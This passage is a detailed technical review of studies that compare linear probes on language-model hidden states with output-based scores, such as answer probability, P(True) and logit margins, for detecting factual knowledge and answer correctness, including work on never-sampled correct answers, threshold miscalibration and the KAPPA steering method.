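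A probe could still have fitted the training data well by detecting only likelihood, because the correct example was always the model's own first choice and the wrong one was usually less probable. But such a probe should do about as well on the test questions as answer probability does, and the actual probe did better.

Another risk is that the training questions contain facts that help with the test questions, or that correct answers share some feature of wording. The researchers checked for this in a later version of the paper, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained classifiers on only the text of the questions and answers, represented either as weighted word counts or as the average of the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Some of these classifiers were multi-layer neural networks, which are much more flexible than a linear probe.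 They fitted at least 95% of the training examples but scored between 49% and 51% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. The linear probe on hidden states scored 64%.

### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. It also had the highest K* in every combination. To test significance, the researchers split the questions for each combination into 50 groups, computed K for each group, and ran a paired t-test between the probe and the best external score. All the differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The 12 results are not fully independent, because each model had one probe for all four relations, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

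The average relative gap in K was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. If the overall average of 40% weights the three models equally, Mistral's gap was about 49%.

These percentages don't mean that the models knew 40% more facts internally. They mean that the probe put 40% more pairs in the right order than the best external score did. The absolute difference depends on the starting point. If the external score has a K of E and the relative gap is r, the probe's K is E × (1 + r). This can't exceed 1, so the absolute gap, E × r, can be at most r / (1 + r):

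| Model | Relative gap | Probe's K if the best external K were 0.50 | Largest possible absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Average of the three | 40% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.36 |

For Llama, the probe correctly ordered at most 12 more pairs per hundred than the best external score. The practical gain was smaller when the probe chose among answers the models had sampled. Average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding.

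P(True) was the best external score in every combination, and it explains why Llama's gap is so small. Llama's answer probabilities were much further behind the probe than its P(True) was, so Llama could often identify a correct answer when asked about it, even if it was unlikely to generate that answer. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge excludes anything that shows up in such a judgement. The 14% gap therefore understates how much more Llama's hidden states contain than its generated answers show.

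However, the gap between the probe and answer probability is hard to interpret because the researchers built the candidate lists in a way that puts answer probability at a disadvantage. Suppose a model encodes no information about who someone's spouse is. It generates a list of wrong names, and the researchers add the gold answer, which the model would almost never generate. Answer probability will rank the gold answer at or near the bottom, so K will be close to 0. A probe that scores the same names at random will have an average K of 0.5, beating answer probability without detecting any knowledge. P(True) is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend directly on how likely the model is to generate an answer, though a model may also assign a higher P(True) to names it would generate itself.

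### Whether a better external score could close the gap

The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared it with three. They had also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, on several scales, but dropped this after poor early results. An untested external score might do better than those three, in which case the gap they measured for this probe is too large. But a better internal score than their linear probe would widen the gap. The 40% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on hidden knowledge in these models.

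The study did not separately test the probability of an answer's first token, an external signal close to what Tao and colleagues used. That score wouldn't have helped with the Volvo B58. If "Volvo" and "BMW" are single tokens, both correct answers would rank above "Stellantis" but below all three BMW answers, giving a K of 2/8.

Combinations of scores look more promising. Subtracting answer probability from P(True) lowers the score for "BMW" from 0.941 to 0.180, because the model is very likely to generate that answer. "Volvo Buses" stays at 0.980 and "BMW Group" falls to 0.979. This gives a K of 7/8, better than any of the three external scores and just short of the probe. A formula that fits one example is easy to find after seeing the answers, and this one relies on a difference of 0.001. But it uses only the model's outputs, so it is an external score, and the definition requires the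 probe to beat such formulas across the whole dataset.

The probe also had labelled training data, while P(True) had none. This matters because the two are more alike than they seem. If h is the last layer's hidden state, and u_A and u_B are the model's fixed weights for the "correct" and "incorrect" logits, P(True) ranks answers by

(u_A − u_B) · h

A linear probe ranks answers by w · h, a weighted sum of the hidden state h. P(True) also uses a weighted sum of a hidden state, but its weights come from the model's own training. The researchers fitted the probe's weights to 4,000 labelled answers on the same four relations, then picked the layer that performed best on a development set. Some of the probe's advantage may come from this tuning.

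The researchers could also have used labelled data to try to improve the external scores, by choosing among several P(True) prompts, adding solved examples to the prompt, or fitting a weighted combination of the three scores. Their prompt had no solved examples, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without them. Recalibrating the scores would not have helped, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Giving the internal and external methods the same labels would show more clearly how much of the gap depends on access to hidden states.

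An early experiment by Gekhman and colleagues ruled out a difference in prompts as the explanation for the gap. The probe normally read the hidden state from a text in which the model seemed to have just answered the question, while P(True) came from a prompt that asked the model to assess a proposed answer. When the researchers trained the probe on hidden states from the assessment prompt instead, it performed about as well. The information was therefore present while the model was judging the answer, and the probe recovered more of it than the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect" reflected. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces a similar loss to the last step between hidden state and answer, and concludes that the knowledge is not really hidden.

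Finally, the definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, but the experiment used only one phrasing per question to save computation. A model might rank the candidates well for "Who is the author of this book?" and badly for "Who wrote this book?", so the results may partly reflect the wording of the templates. This doesn't clearly favour the probe, since every score used the same phrasing. But averaging P(True) over several phrasings would also count as an external score and might remove some random error.

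The results are good evidence that these models' hidden states contain information about specific facts that isn't reflected in the usual output scores. They are weaker evidence for hidden knowledge in the strict sense, because the best external score is still unknown.

### Larger models and other tests

The main experiment took a lot of computation, since each question required a thousand samples, a judgement of every distinct answer and several scores for each. This limited it to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the later version of the paper, Gekhman and colleagues added a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is still a small model by the standards of 2026. They present this experiment as evidence that larger models have hidden knowledge too.

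They also suggest that the gap might arise from post-training, the training that follows initial text prediction. Post-training may concentrate a model's probability on a single answer. A correct answer that was once plausible could then become very unlikely, even though the model still encodes that it is correct. Post-training might also favour fluent answers over accurate ones. The experiment used only instruct models, so it can't separate these effects from those of the original training. Running it on the base versions of the same models would help. The idea fits the difference that Orgad and colleagues found between the base and instruct versions of Mistral.

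*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on a model's own hidden states predicts the correctness of its answers better than a probe trained on another model's. Across five datasets and three target models, using the model's own states gave effectively no advantage over using those of strong outside models. The paper suggests this may be because models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's states can help predict another's errors. In cases where the models disagreed, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions.

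This result doesn't contradict Gekhman and colleagues. If two models have learned who wrote a book, a probe on either one could rank the candidate authors correctly, and each model would still encode the fact. The result does weaken the stronger claim that a model's hidden states contain much information about its own correctness that no other model could supply.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that the difference between probes and the models' own choices was comparatively small on tests of knowledge and much larger on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Llama's small gap under P(True) fits the same pattern, since there too the model is given the answer and only has to judge it.

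## Correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues found that all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of questions. They manually added the gold answer to the list of candidates and scored it along with the rest. The probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. The researchers describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

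The gold answer itself was missing from the samples more often, on 64% of questions, because a model sometimes produced only a different correct wording. For example, on the question about the Volvo B58, Gemma generated "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", so the question does not count towards the 9%.

Adding the gold answer raised K*, the share of questions on which a score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, in all 12 combinations of model and relation when the probe scored the answers. With answer probability as the score, K* fell in seven combinations and rose in none. An answer that 1,000 samples missed will hardly ever be more probable than all the answers they found. If the model had already generated another correct wording, adding the improbable one could also place a correct answer below a wrong one on a question that had been ranked perfectly.

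Gekhman and colleagues also report a stricter figure, 7.2% of questions. To count, a question has to meet three conditions:

- None of the 1,000 samples is correct.
- The model gives the gold answer a probability below 0.01.
- The probe ranks every correct answer above every wrong one (K* = 1).

The cases in the 9% already meet all of these conditions except the limit on probability, and that limit should exclude almost none of them. If the gold answer had a probability of 0.01, the chance that all 1,000 samples would miss it is about 4 in 100,000. Gekhman and colleagues don't explain why the figure drops anyway. They may have averaged the two figures over different sets of questions. Another possible reason is that their formula multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens but leaves out the probability that the model stops there. Suppose the gold answer is "Alexandre Dumas" and a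 model always answers "Alexandre Dumas fils", the name of his son. The formula then gives the father's name a probability near 1, although the model never answers with it.

### How improbable a missed answer is

If each sample has a probability p of being correct, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss is (1 − p)^1000:

| Probability of a correct answer | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss |
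|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.003 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.004% |

For a single question, 1,000 misses put an upper limit of about 0.003 on the combined probability of all correct wordings, at 95% confidence, but no lower limit. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand can be missing from the samples just like one with a probability of one in a billion, though another 1,000 samples would include the more likely answer 63% of the time. Of a hundred questions where the combined probability is 0.003, about five will end up in the never-sampled group by chance.

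The researchers could have used a stricter threshold, because they can compute the probability of the gold answer directly. Their threshold of 0.01 is looser than the limit the samples already imply. Counting the gold answers with a probability below one in a million would have shown how many were beyond the reach of any practical amount of sampling. The researchers do show that more samples bring diminishing returns. On questions about authors, the last 200 samples from Mistral added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

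These results apply to one prompt at one temperature. Gekhman and colleagues did not try to optimise the prompt, and they say that a carefully written one might do significantly better. Some of the missing answers may appear more often with a different wording.

Judge errors matter more here than for K, because wrongly rejecting a single correct answer can make a sampled fact look as if it was never sampled. The hand check does not rule out an average of more than one such error per spouse question. The true rate is probably much lower, but how much lower is unknown.

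Even with these doubts, the missing answers are much harder to elicit than the ones Tao and colleagues found among a model's high-probability candidates, and sampling a few dozen answers will not produce them.

### Choosing one answer from 1,000

Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve a model's accuracy, by letting it choose among the sampled answers. These are the results in percent:

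| How the answer was chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
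| Perfect selector, samples only | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Taking a majority vote instead of the greedy answer gained 0.8 points on average, and taking the most probable sample gained 1.1. These gains require no access to hidden states and come from questions where greedy decoding missed an answer to which the model assigned a higher probability. The probe added another 1.4 points over the most probable sample, and this is the part of the improvement attributable to hidden states.

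A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, would reach 44.3%. The probe reaches 23.7%, and the 20.6-point gap comes from questions where the model generated a correct answer but the probe preferred a wrong one. Sampling the missing correct answers that the probe would have picked would raise its accuracy by only 8.3 points, to 32.0%, so poor selection lowered accuracy far more than the absence of those answers. The 8.3-point gain is close to the 9% figure because both mostly cover the same questions.

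Once the gold answer is on every list, a perfect selector scores 100%, so the probe's 32.0% means it chose a wrong answer on 68% of questions even though a right one was available. The 32.0% should therefore be compared with 100%, not 44.3%. Nobody could obtain this accuracy in practice, because adding the gold answer requires knowing it. Gekhman and colleagues describe the step as a further 40% relative improvement over greedy decoding that sampling can't reach. This 40% is unrelated to the 40% gap in K.

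Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe here, since a high K doesn't guarantee that the top answer is right. In an appendix, Gekhman and colleagues connect K and selection with a formula. If n samples each have a probability p of being correct, and a correct answer outranks a wrong one with probability K, the chance that the top-ranked answer is correct is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ × [1 − (1 − Kⁿ⁻ⁱ)ⁱ]

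where the sum runs over i, the number of correct samples, from 0 to n. The first part is the probability of drawing exactly i correct answers, and the bracket is the probability that at least one of them outranks all the wrong ones. When i is 0 the bracket is 0, so if p is zero, no value of K helps. When there is one correct answer and 200 wrong ones, a K of 0.99 gives 0.99²⁰⁰, or only 13%.

The formula is only valid if the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because every comparison involving a given correct answer uses the same score for it. For a random score, K is 0.5, and the formula gives a practically zero chance of ranking one correct answer above 200 wrong ones, when the true chance is 1 in 201.

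### Could chance or wording explain the 9 percent?

A random score puts the gold answer first among m wrong candidates with probability 1/(m + 1). Gekhman and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be estimated from their data on spouse questions. The judge labeled 314,880 answers to 1,270 test questions, or about 248 per question. With that many candidates, a random score would put the gold answer first 0.4% of the time. Only 56% of questions had no correct sample, so a random score would put a never-sampled gold answer first on about 0.2% of all questions, compared with 9% for the probe.

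The real chance level is higher, because short lists raise the average chance of success more than long ones lower it. If half the lists had 10 wrong candidates and half had 486, the average length would still be 248, but a random score would succeed on 4.6% of these questions, or 2.6% of all questions. Many candidates are also variants of one another, such as "BMW" and "BMW Group", and tend to get similar scores, so a list of 248 strings may contain only a few dozen distinct answers. But to reach 9% by chance, each list would need to have only about five independent wrong candidates. That is implausible for questions about spouses, so luck alone almost certainly doesn't explain the result.

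A more serious worry is that the gold answer is worded differently from its competitors, because it comes from Wikidata and the model wrote the rest. The probe could have learned to favour Wikidata's style in training, where every correct example exactly matched the gold wording and the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces more oddly phrased answers. It would then score the added answer higher even without any information about the fact. The probe scored the gold wording "Volvo Buses" much higher than "Volvo", which fits this explanation but fits a preference for the more precise answer equally well.

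Gekhman and colleagues' text-only classifiers did no better than guessing, which is evidence that style does not reveal which answers are correct. But that test used only Qwen3-32B, and the classifiers fit their training examples almost perfectly, which suggests that they memorised names and could have missed a weak but general cue such as length or punctuation. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that when models answer freely, a baseline with just ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on hidden states. Applying a similar baseline to the never-sampled answers would be a better check.

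Even that check would not rule out that the probe ranks the gold answer first because the name is familiar. The gold answer to a spouse question is always a real person's name, while a model that hasn't learned the answer may generate invented names. Its hidden states may reflect that a name is familiar without linking it to the person in the question. A classifier given only the words can't detect this, because it has no information about which unfamiliar names are real. The obvious control would be to add the gold answer from a different question of the same type, such as another celebrity's spouse, and count how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened nearly as often as with the right spouse, familiarity would explain most of the 9%. Gekhman and colleagues report no such control, so it remains uncertain how much of the 9% reflects knowledge of the particular fact.

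### Recognising an answer without producing it

If the result is sound, these answers must be easier for the model to recognise than to produce. This is partly because the probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after reading both the question and the gold answer, whereas the model has only the question when it starts to generate an answer. The probe can show that the hidden state encodes a match between the two, but not that the answer was present in the hidden states while the model was generating its own answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model "knows the answer but fails to say it".

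Some facts may be stored in a form that the model can use only when the answer comes first. A model trained on "this novelist wrote that book" learns to get from the novelist to the book, but naming the book's author requires getting from the book to the novelist. Adding the correct answer by hand would give the model the missing starting point. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that such reversed questions were much harder for 13 models to answer than direct ones, but not much harder to verify. For nine of the models, the reversed questions were easier to verify.

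Generating an answer also requires getting every token right, whereas judging it takes only one decision. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right one, and at some stages they judged well above chance while producing almost nothing correct. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually. Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgements right and almost none of the open questions. A weak association can be enough for a correct judgement but not enough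 to make the right name more likely than every other name in the vocabulary. The answers that never appeared in the samples may be facts that the models learned only weakly.

A model that recognizes a correct answer can also accept other answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models generated only the new answer but still confirmed both.

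A low probability for the first token is enough to keep an answer out of the samples. If that token has a probability of 0.0005, the whole answer has at most that probability, and 1,000 samples will miss it at least 61% of the time, even if the model would always complete it correctly. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models only the first token of the gold answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand. Many never-sampled answers probably resemble the lower-ranked group.

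The first token is also a hint, because it can be a whole first name, which rules out most other people. To separate the hint from what the model already encoded, Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones that had the same answer type and the same initial probability. The models continued the right ones more confidently. But when they searched over possible first characters without using the gold answer, accuracy improved little, because the models still ranked their own wrong beginning above the right one.

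Gekhman and colleagues ask whether these failures are like the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't produce a word they know. Sok and colleagues also make the comparison, but call it a motivating analogy that implies no shared mechanism. Roger Brown and David McNeill studied the state experimentally in 1966. People in it can often describe the word's meaning or give its first letter, and hearing its first sound often brings the word back. Supplying a model with the first token of an answer has a similar effect. People can also recognise information that they can't recall. The comparison is useful because it distinguishes failing to produce an answer from lacking it.

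The parallel fails in several ways. A person with a word on the tip of their tongue knows they are searching for it and usually rejects the wrong words that come to mind, whereas Gemma was confident in "BMW". The word often comes to the person later, but a model whose parameters don't change gives the answer the same tiny probability each time it gets the same prompt. A person also recognises the word by their own judgement, while here a classifier trained by the researchers ranked the candidates, though the model's own judgement might have agreed with it. Cases can count toward the 9% and the 7.2% even if P(True) succeeds, so both figures may include answers that the model would have picked out correctly if asked about each candidate.

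## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests where the error lies in the final choice

When a model only has to say YES or NO, or pick one of four options, its errors can't come from the right answer being a rare name or having several wordings. If its hidden states favour the right choice and it still picks the wrong one, the information must get lost on the way to that choice. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli had small models check logical arguments and found that most of the information was still present in the output scores. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo place the loss earlier, inside the network, where the signals for the right option and the chosen option point in different directions.

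### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues tested a model on 600 logical arguments, made by writing out 30 patterns of 8 to 16 steps for 20 topics each. The model read the premises and a proposed conclusion, and had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each argument appeared twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change of meaning. In 527 cases, the change turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. In others, it swapped two items, so building the application and testing the module became building the module and testing the application.

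Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also accepted all 503 additional false conclusions that the researchers generated using fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference.

A linear probe on the model's 18th layer reached an AUC of 0.964 on the same 1,200 questions and classified 89.8% of them correctly with a cutoff of 0.5. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern.

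The probe might have succeeded without any logic if the false conclusions merely sounded less plausible. The researchers therefore removed the premises and trained a probe on hidden states from the conclusions alone. It still reached 0.817, so a good part of the signal came from the conclusion. For conclusions containing "not" or another negation, it reached 0.933. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them. On those questions, the hidden states must reflect how the conclusion relates to the premises.

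The researchers then examined the logit margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A model forced to choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin, which requires no probe or training, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The model's output scores therefore contained most of the information about validity that the probe found, even though its answers contained none.

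### How a shifted threshold hides a good ranking

The margin can rank conclusions well and still give the same answer every time, if all its values lie on the same side of zero. Here is an example with six invented margins:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |
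| Valid | 2.5 | YES | NO (wrong) |
| Invalid | 2.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 1.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The margin correctly orders eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at zero, the model says YES to all six conclusions and gets three right. Raising the threshold to 3.5 gets five right, but the AUC stays at 0.89 because moving the threshold doesn't change the order.

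Qwen3-0.6B's margins were also all positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The researchers fitted only a new threshold on 29 of the argument patterns and applied it to the 30th. The threshold was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0%. That method needs no labelled answers, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

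Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have corrected the model's preference for YES without making it much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones.

A threshold fitted for one prompt does not always suit another. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and their order across five models. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance however well the model could rank the examples. Researchers who count only the answers may therefore wrongly conclude that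 a model lacks an ability when the prompt has shifted its margins to one side.

Other small models also favour one answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", turning off step-by-step reasoning where they could. On questions without negation, Qwen3-0.6B correctly judged 99.7% of valid inferences and 3.0% of invalid ones, so it again answered Yes to nearly everything. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 also leaned towards Yes (95.3% correct on valid inferences and 34.9% on invalid ones), while Granite 3.2 8B leaned towards No (40.6% and 90.9%).

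Hasan and colleagues report that a bias towards one answer persists in newer and larger models, but a fixed threshold explains it poorly in the strongest ones. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged 89% of valid inferences and 87% of invalid ones when the question had no negation. Its apparent preference for No came from negated questions, such as those beginning "Does it not follow that". Hasan and colleagues recorded only the answers, so their results cannot show whether the biased models ranked the inferences well internally.

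### Three ways to fail, and a test with mazes

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the margin with a probe:

| Failure | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What could recover the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a different threshold for the output scores |
| Misalignment, or concealment | about 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
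| Absence | low | about as low | nothing that reads this model's states with a linear probe |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic questions was mostly miscalibration. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076. No threshold can recover this part of the failure, which Villuri and colleagues count as concealment.

One test checks whether the method would also report an absence, using proposed answers that don't by themselves reveal whether they are correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

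Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The short-path result fits poorly with the study's main conclusion. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.118, larger than on any of the logic tests, and this test had the best protection against surface cues. The margin retained about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing on the logic questions (0.387 out of 0.464), but less than half on the short paths (0.087 out of 0.204). Output scores may preserve a model's judgement well when the model is good at the task and poorly when it has only partly worked out the answer.

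### Results by model size

The probe's lead on the logic questions shrank as the models grew:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
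| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could answer freely, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Its margins were well centred, so this was a separate failure to follow the answer format. Reading the margin directly avoided the problem.

The probe's lead shrinks partly because the margin makes fewer errors in larger models, leaving less room for improvement. At 0.6B, the margin misordered 11.3% of pairs and the probe 3.6%, a reduction of about two-thirds. At 8B, the margin misordered only 2.0% of pairs, and the probe still made roughly 40% fewer errors. On the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other argument patterns chose correctly 63.4% of the time.

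The 0.6B model already preferred YES before post-training, with margins in its base version averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base 4B model's margins were close to centred on zero. This fault therefore doesn't support the idea that post-training hides knowledge the base model would have expressed, though it isn't direct evidence about recall of facts.

### Ten features of a written answer

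Villuri and colleagues chose one-word answers after an earlier experiment in which the models wrote the conclusions themselves. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The researchers then trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness. When two large language models judged correctness, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, against 0.818 for the probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be detected from the text alone.

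The labelling method also affected the results. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, the probe (0.856) nearly matched the ten features (0.870). But keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on the answer's visible form, so a probe that detects form will appear to detect correctness.

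Other work has found the same weakness in tests of methods for detecting false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than the best prompt-based baseline, which included the question's category as a guide to its difficulty. Their advantage was larger, 7.4 points, when predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. The model's computation has to determine which of these it does, but it need not represent whether the answer is true.

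Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve error detection when a classifier already has the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and its consistency across repeated samples. On multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. When the baseline classifier also had the full text of Llama's responses, the gain from hidden states fell to 0.039. The measured benefit of a probe can therefore depend on how much of the visible output the baseline includes.

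Li and colleagues found gains of only 0.0016 and 0.0040 on their second task, in which the models had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness. These small gains are weaker evidence against hidden knowledge than they seem, because the study counted an answer as wrong only if the catalogue number did not exist, and the same numbers could appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier given only the number reached 0.983 for Qwen, probably because it had learned which numbers were real.

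These results show that a study of written answers needs a surface baseline. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that hidden states contain nothing beyond surface cues. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues ranked were also mostly short names, which offer fewer of these cues than whole sentences.

### The right option and the chosen option

Park and colleagues trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. Both use the state at the end of a phrase such as "The correct answer is (", when the model has read the question and all the options and is about to name one.

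The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on eleven benchmarks with three or four options per question. The prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate. The knowledge probes' lead over the models' own choices depended strongly on the subject. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the lead was about 20 points for both models. On ARC-Challenge and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, both built from exam questions, the lead was at most 0.2 points.

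The gap on TruthfulQA was smaller in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, it was 22.2 points at 4B, 14.2 at 14B and 9.6 at 32B.

The researchers also built an intervention, KAPPA, that changes the hidden state so that the model's choice follows the knowledge probe. Each probe gives every option a score. Suppose the prediction probe scores three options at 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, which means the model is about to choose the first, and the knowledge probe scores them at 0.3, 1.2 and −0.9. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that replaces the prediction scores with the knowledge scores, so the second option now leads. If h is the hidden state, W the matrix of the prediction probe's weights, and p and k the two lists of scores, the new hidden state is

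h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(αk − p)

With α at 1, the new prediction scores equal the knowledge scores. In the experiments α was 30 when the researchers changed one layer and 10 when they changed several, so they pushed the model towards the probe's choice much harder than the basic version would. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent, with changes to six layers:

| Benchmark | Model alone | Knowledge probe | Model with KAPPA |
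|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 |
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 59.9 | 89.1 | 76.8 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic problems) | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU Humanities | 58.6 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU STEM | 54.7 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 74.0 | 73.4 | 70.5 |

KAPPA helped most where the knowledge probe was much more accurate than the model. It recovered less of the gap for Qwen2.5, raising its TruthfulQA accuracy from 58.8% to 64.1%, while the probe reached 80.1%. KAPPA can also lower accuracy if the probe is less accurate than the model, as every version of it did for Qwen3-14B on GSM8k, where the model alone scored 63.5% and the probe scored 56.6%.

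A preference for one position, such as always choosing the first option, probably doesn't explain these gaps. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one that gave the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders. They also found that the directions KAPPA changes are, on average, a wide 65 to 70 degrees from those that directly set the logits of the option symbols.

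A model can also be biased towards an option because of its content. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can learn how often "undetermined" is right, and reordering the options doesn't prevent this. Adding a constant to the logit of whichever option means "undetermined" might close part of the gap without access to hidden states. Park and colleagues don't report such a test.

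The question format also accounts for some of the gap. On BBQ-Age, Qwen2.5 answered 89.7% of questions correctly without options and 83.2% in the multiple-choice version, while the knowledge probe reached 92.5%. The grading methods differ, but the model's written answers seem to contain much of what the probe found. This pattern did not appear on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5 scored only 41.7% without options. KAPPA raised that score to 44.2%, using probes trained only on multiple-choice questions.

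The 20-point gap on TruthfulQA is therefore the study's strongest evidence that hidden states contain information the model's choice does not reflect. But the probe had labelled examples from the same benchmark, and the model had none. The probe may also have relied on differences in style between true and false options, and training a classifier on the text of the options alone would show whether such differences exist. The probes mostly failed to transfer between benchmarks, so at least part of what they learned was specific to each one.

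### Whether a threshold can explain hidden factual knowledge

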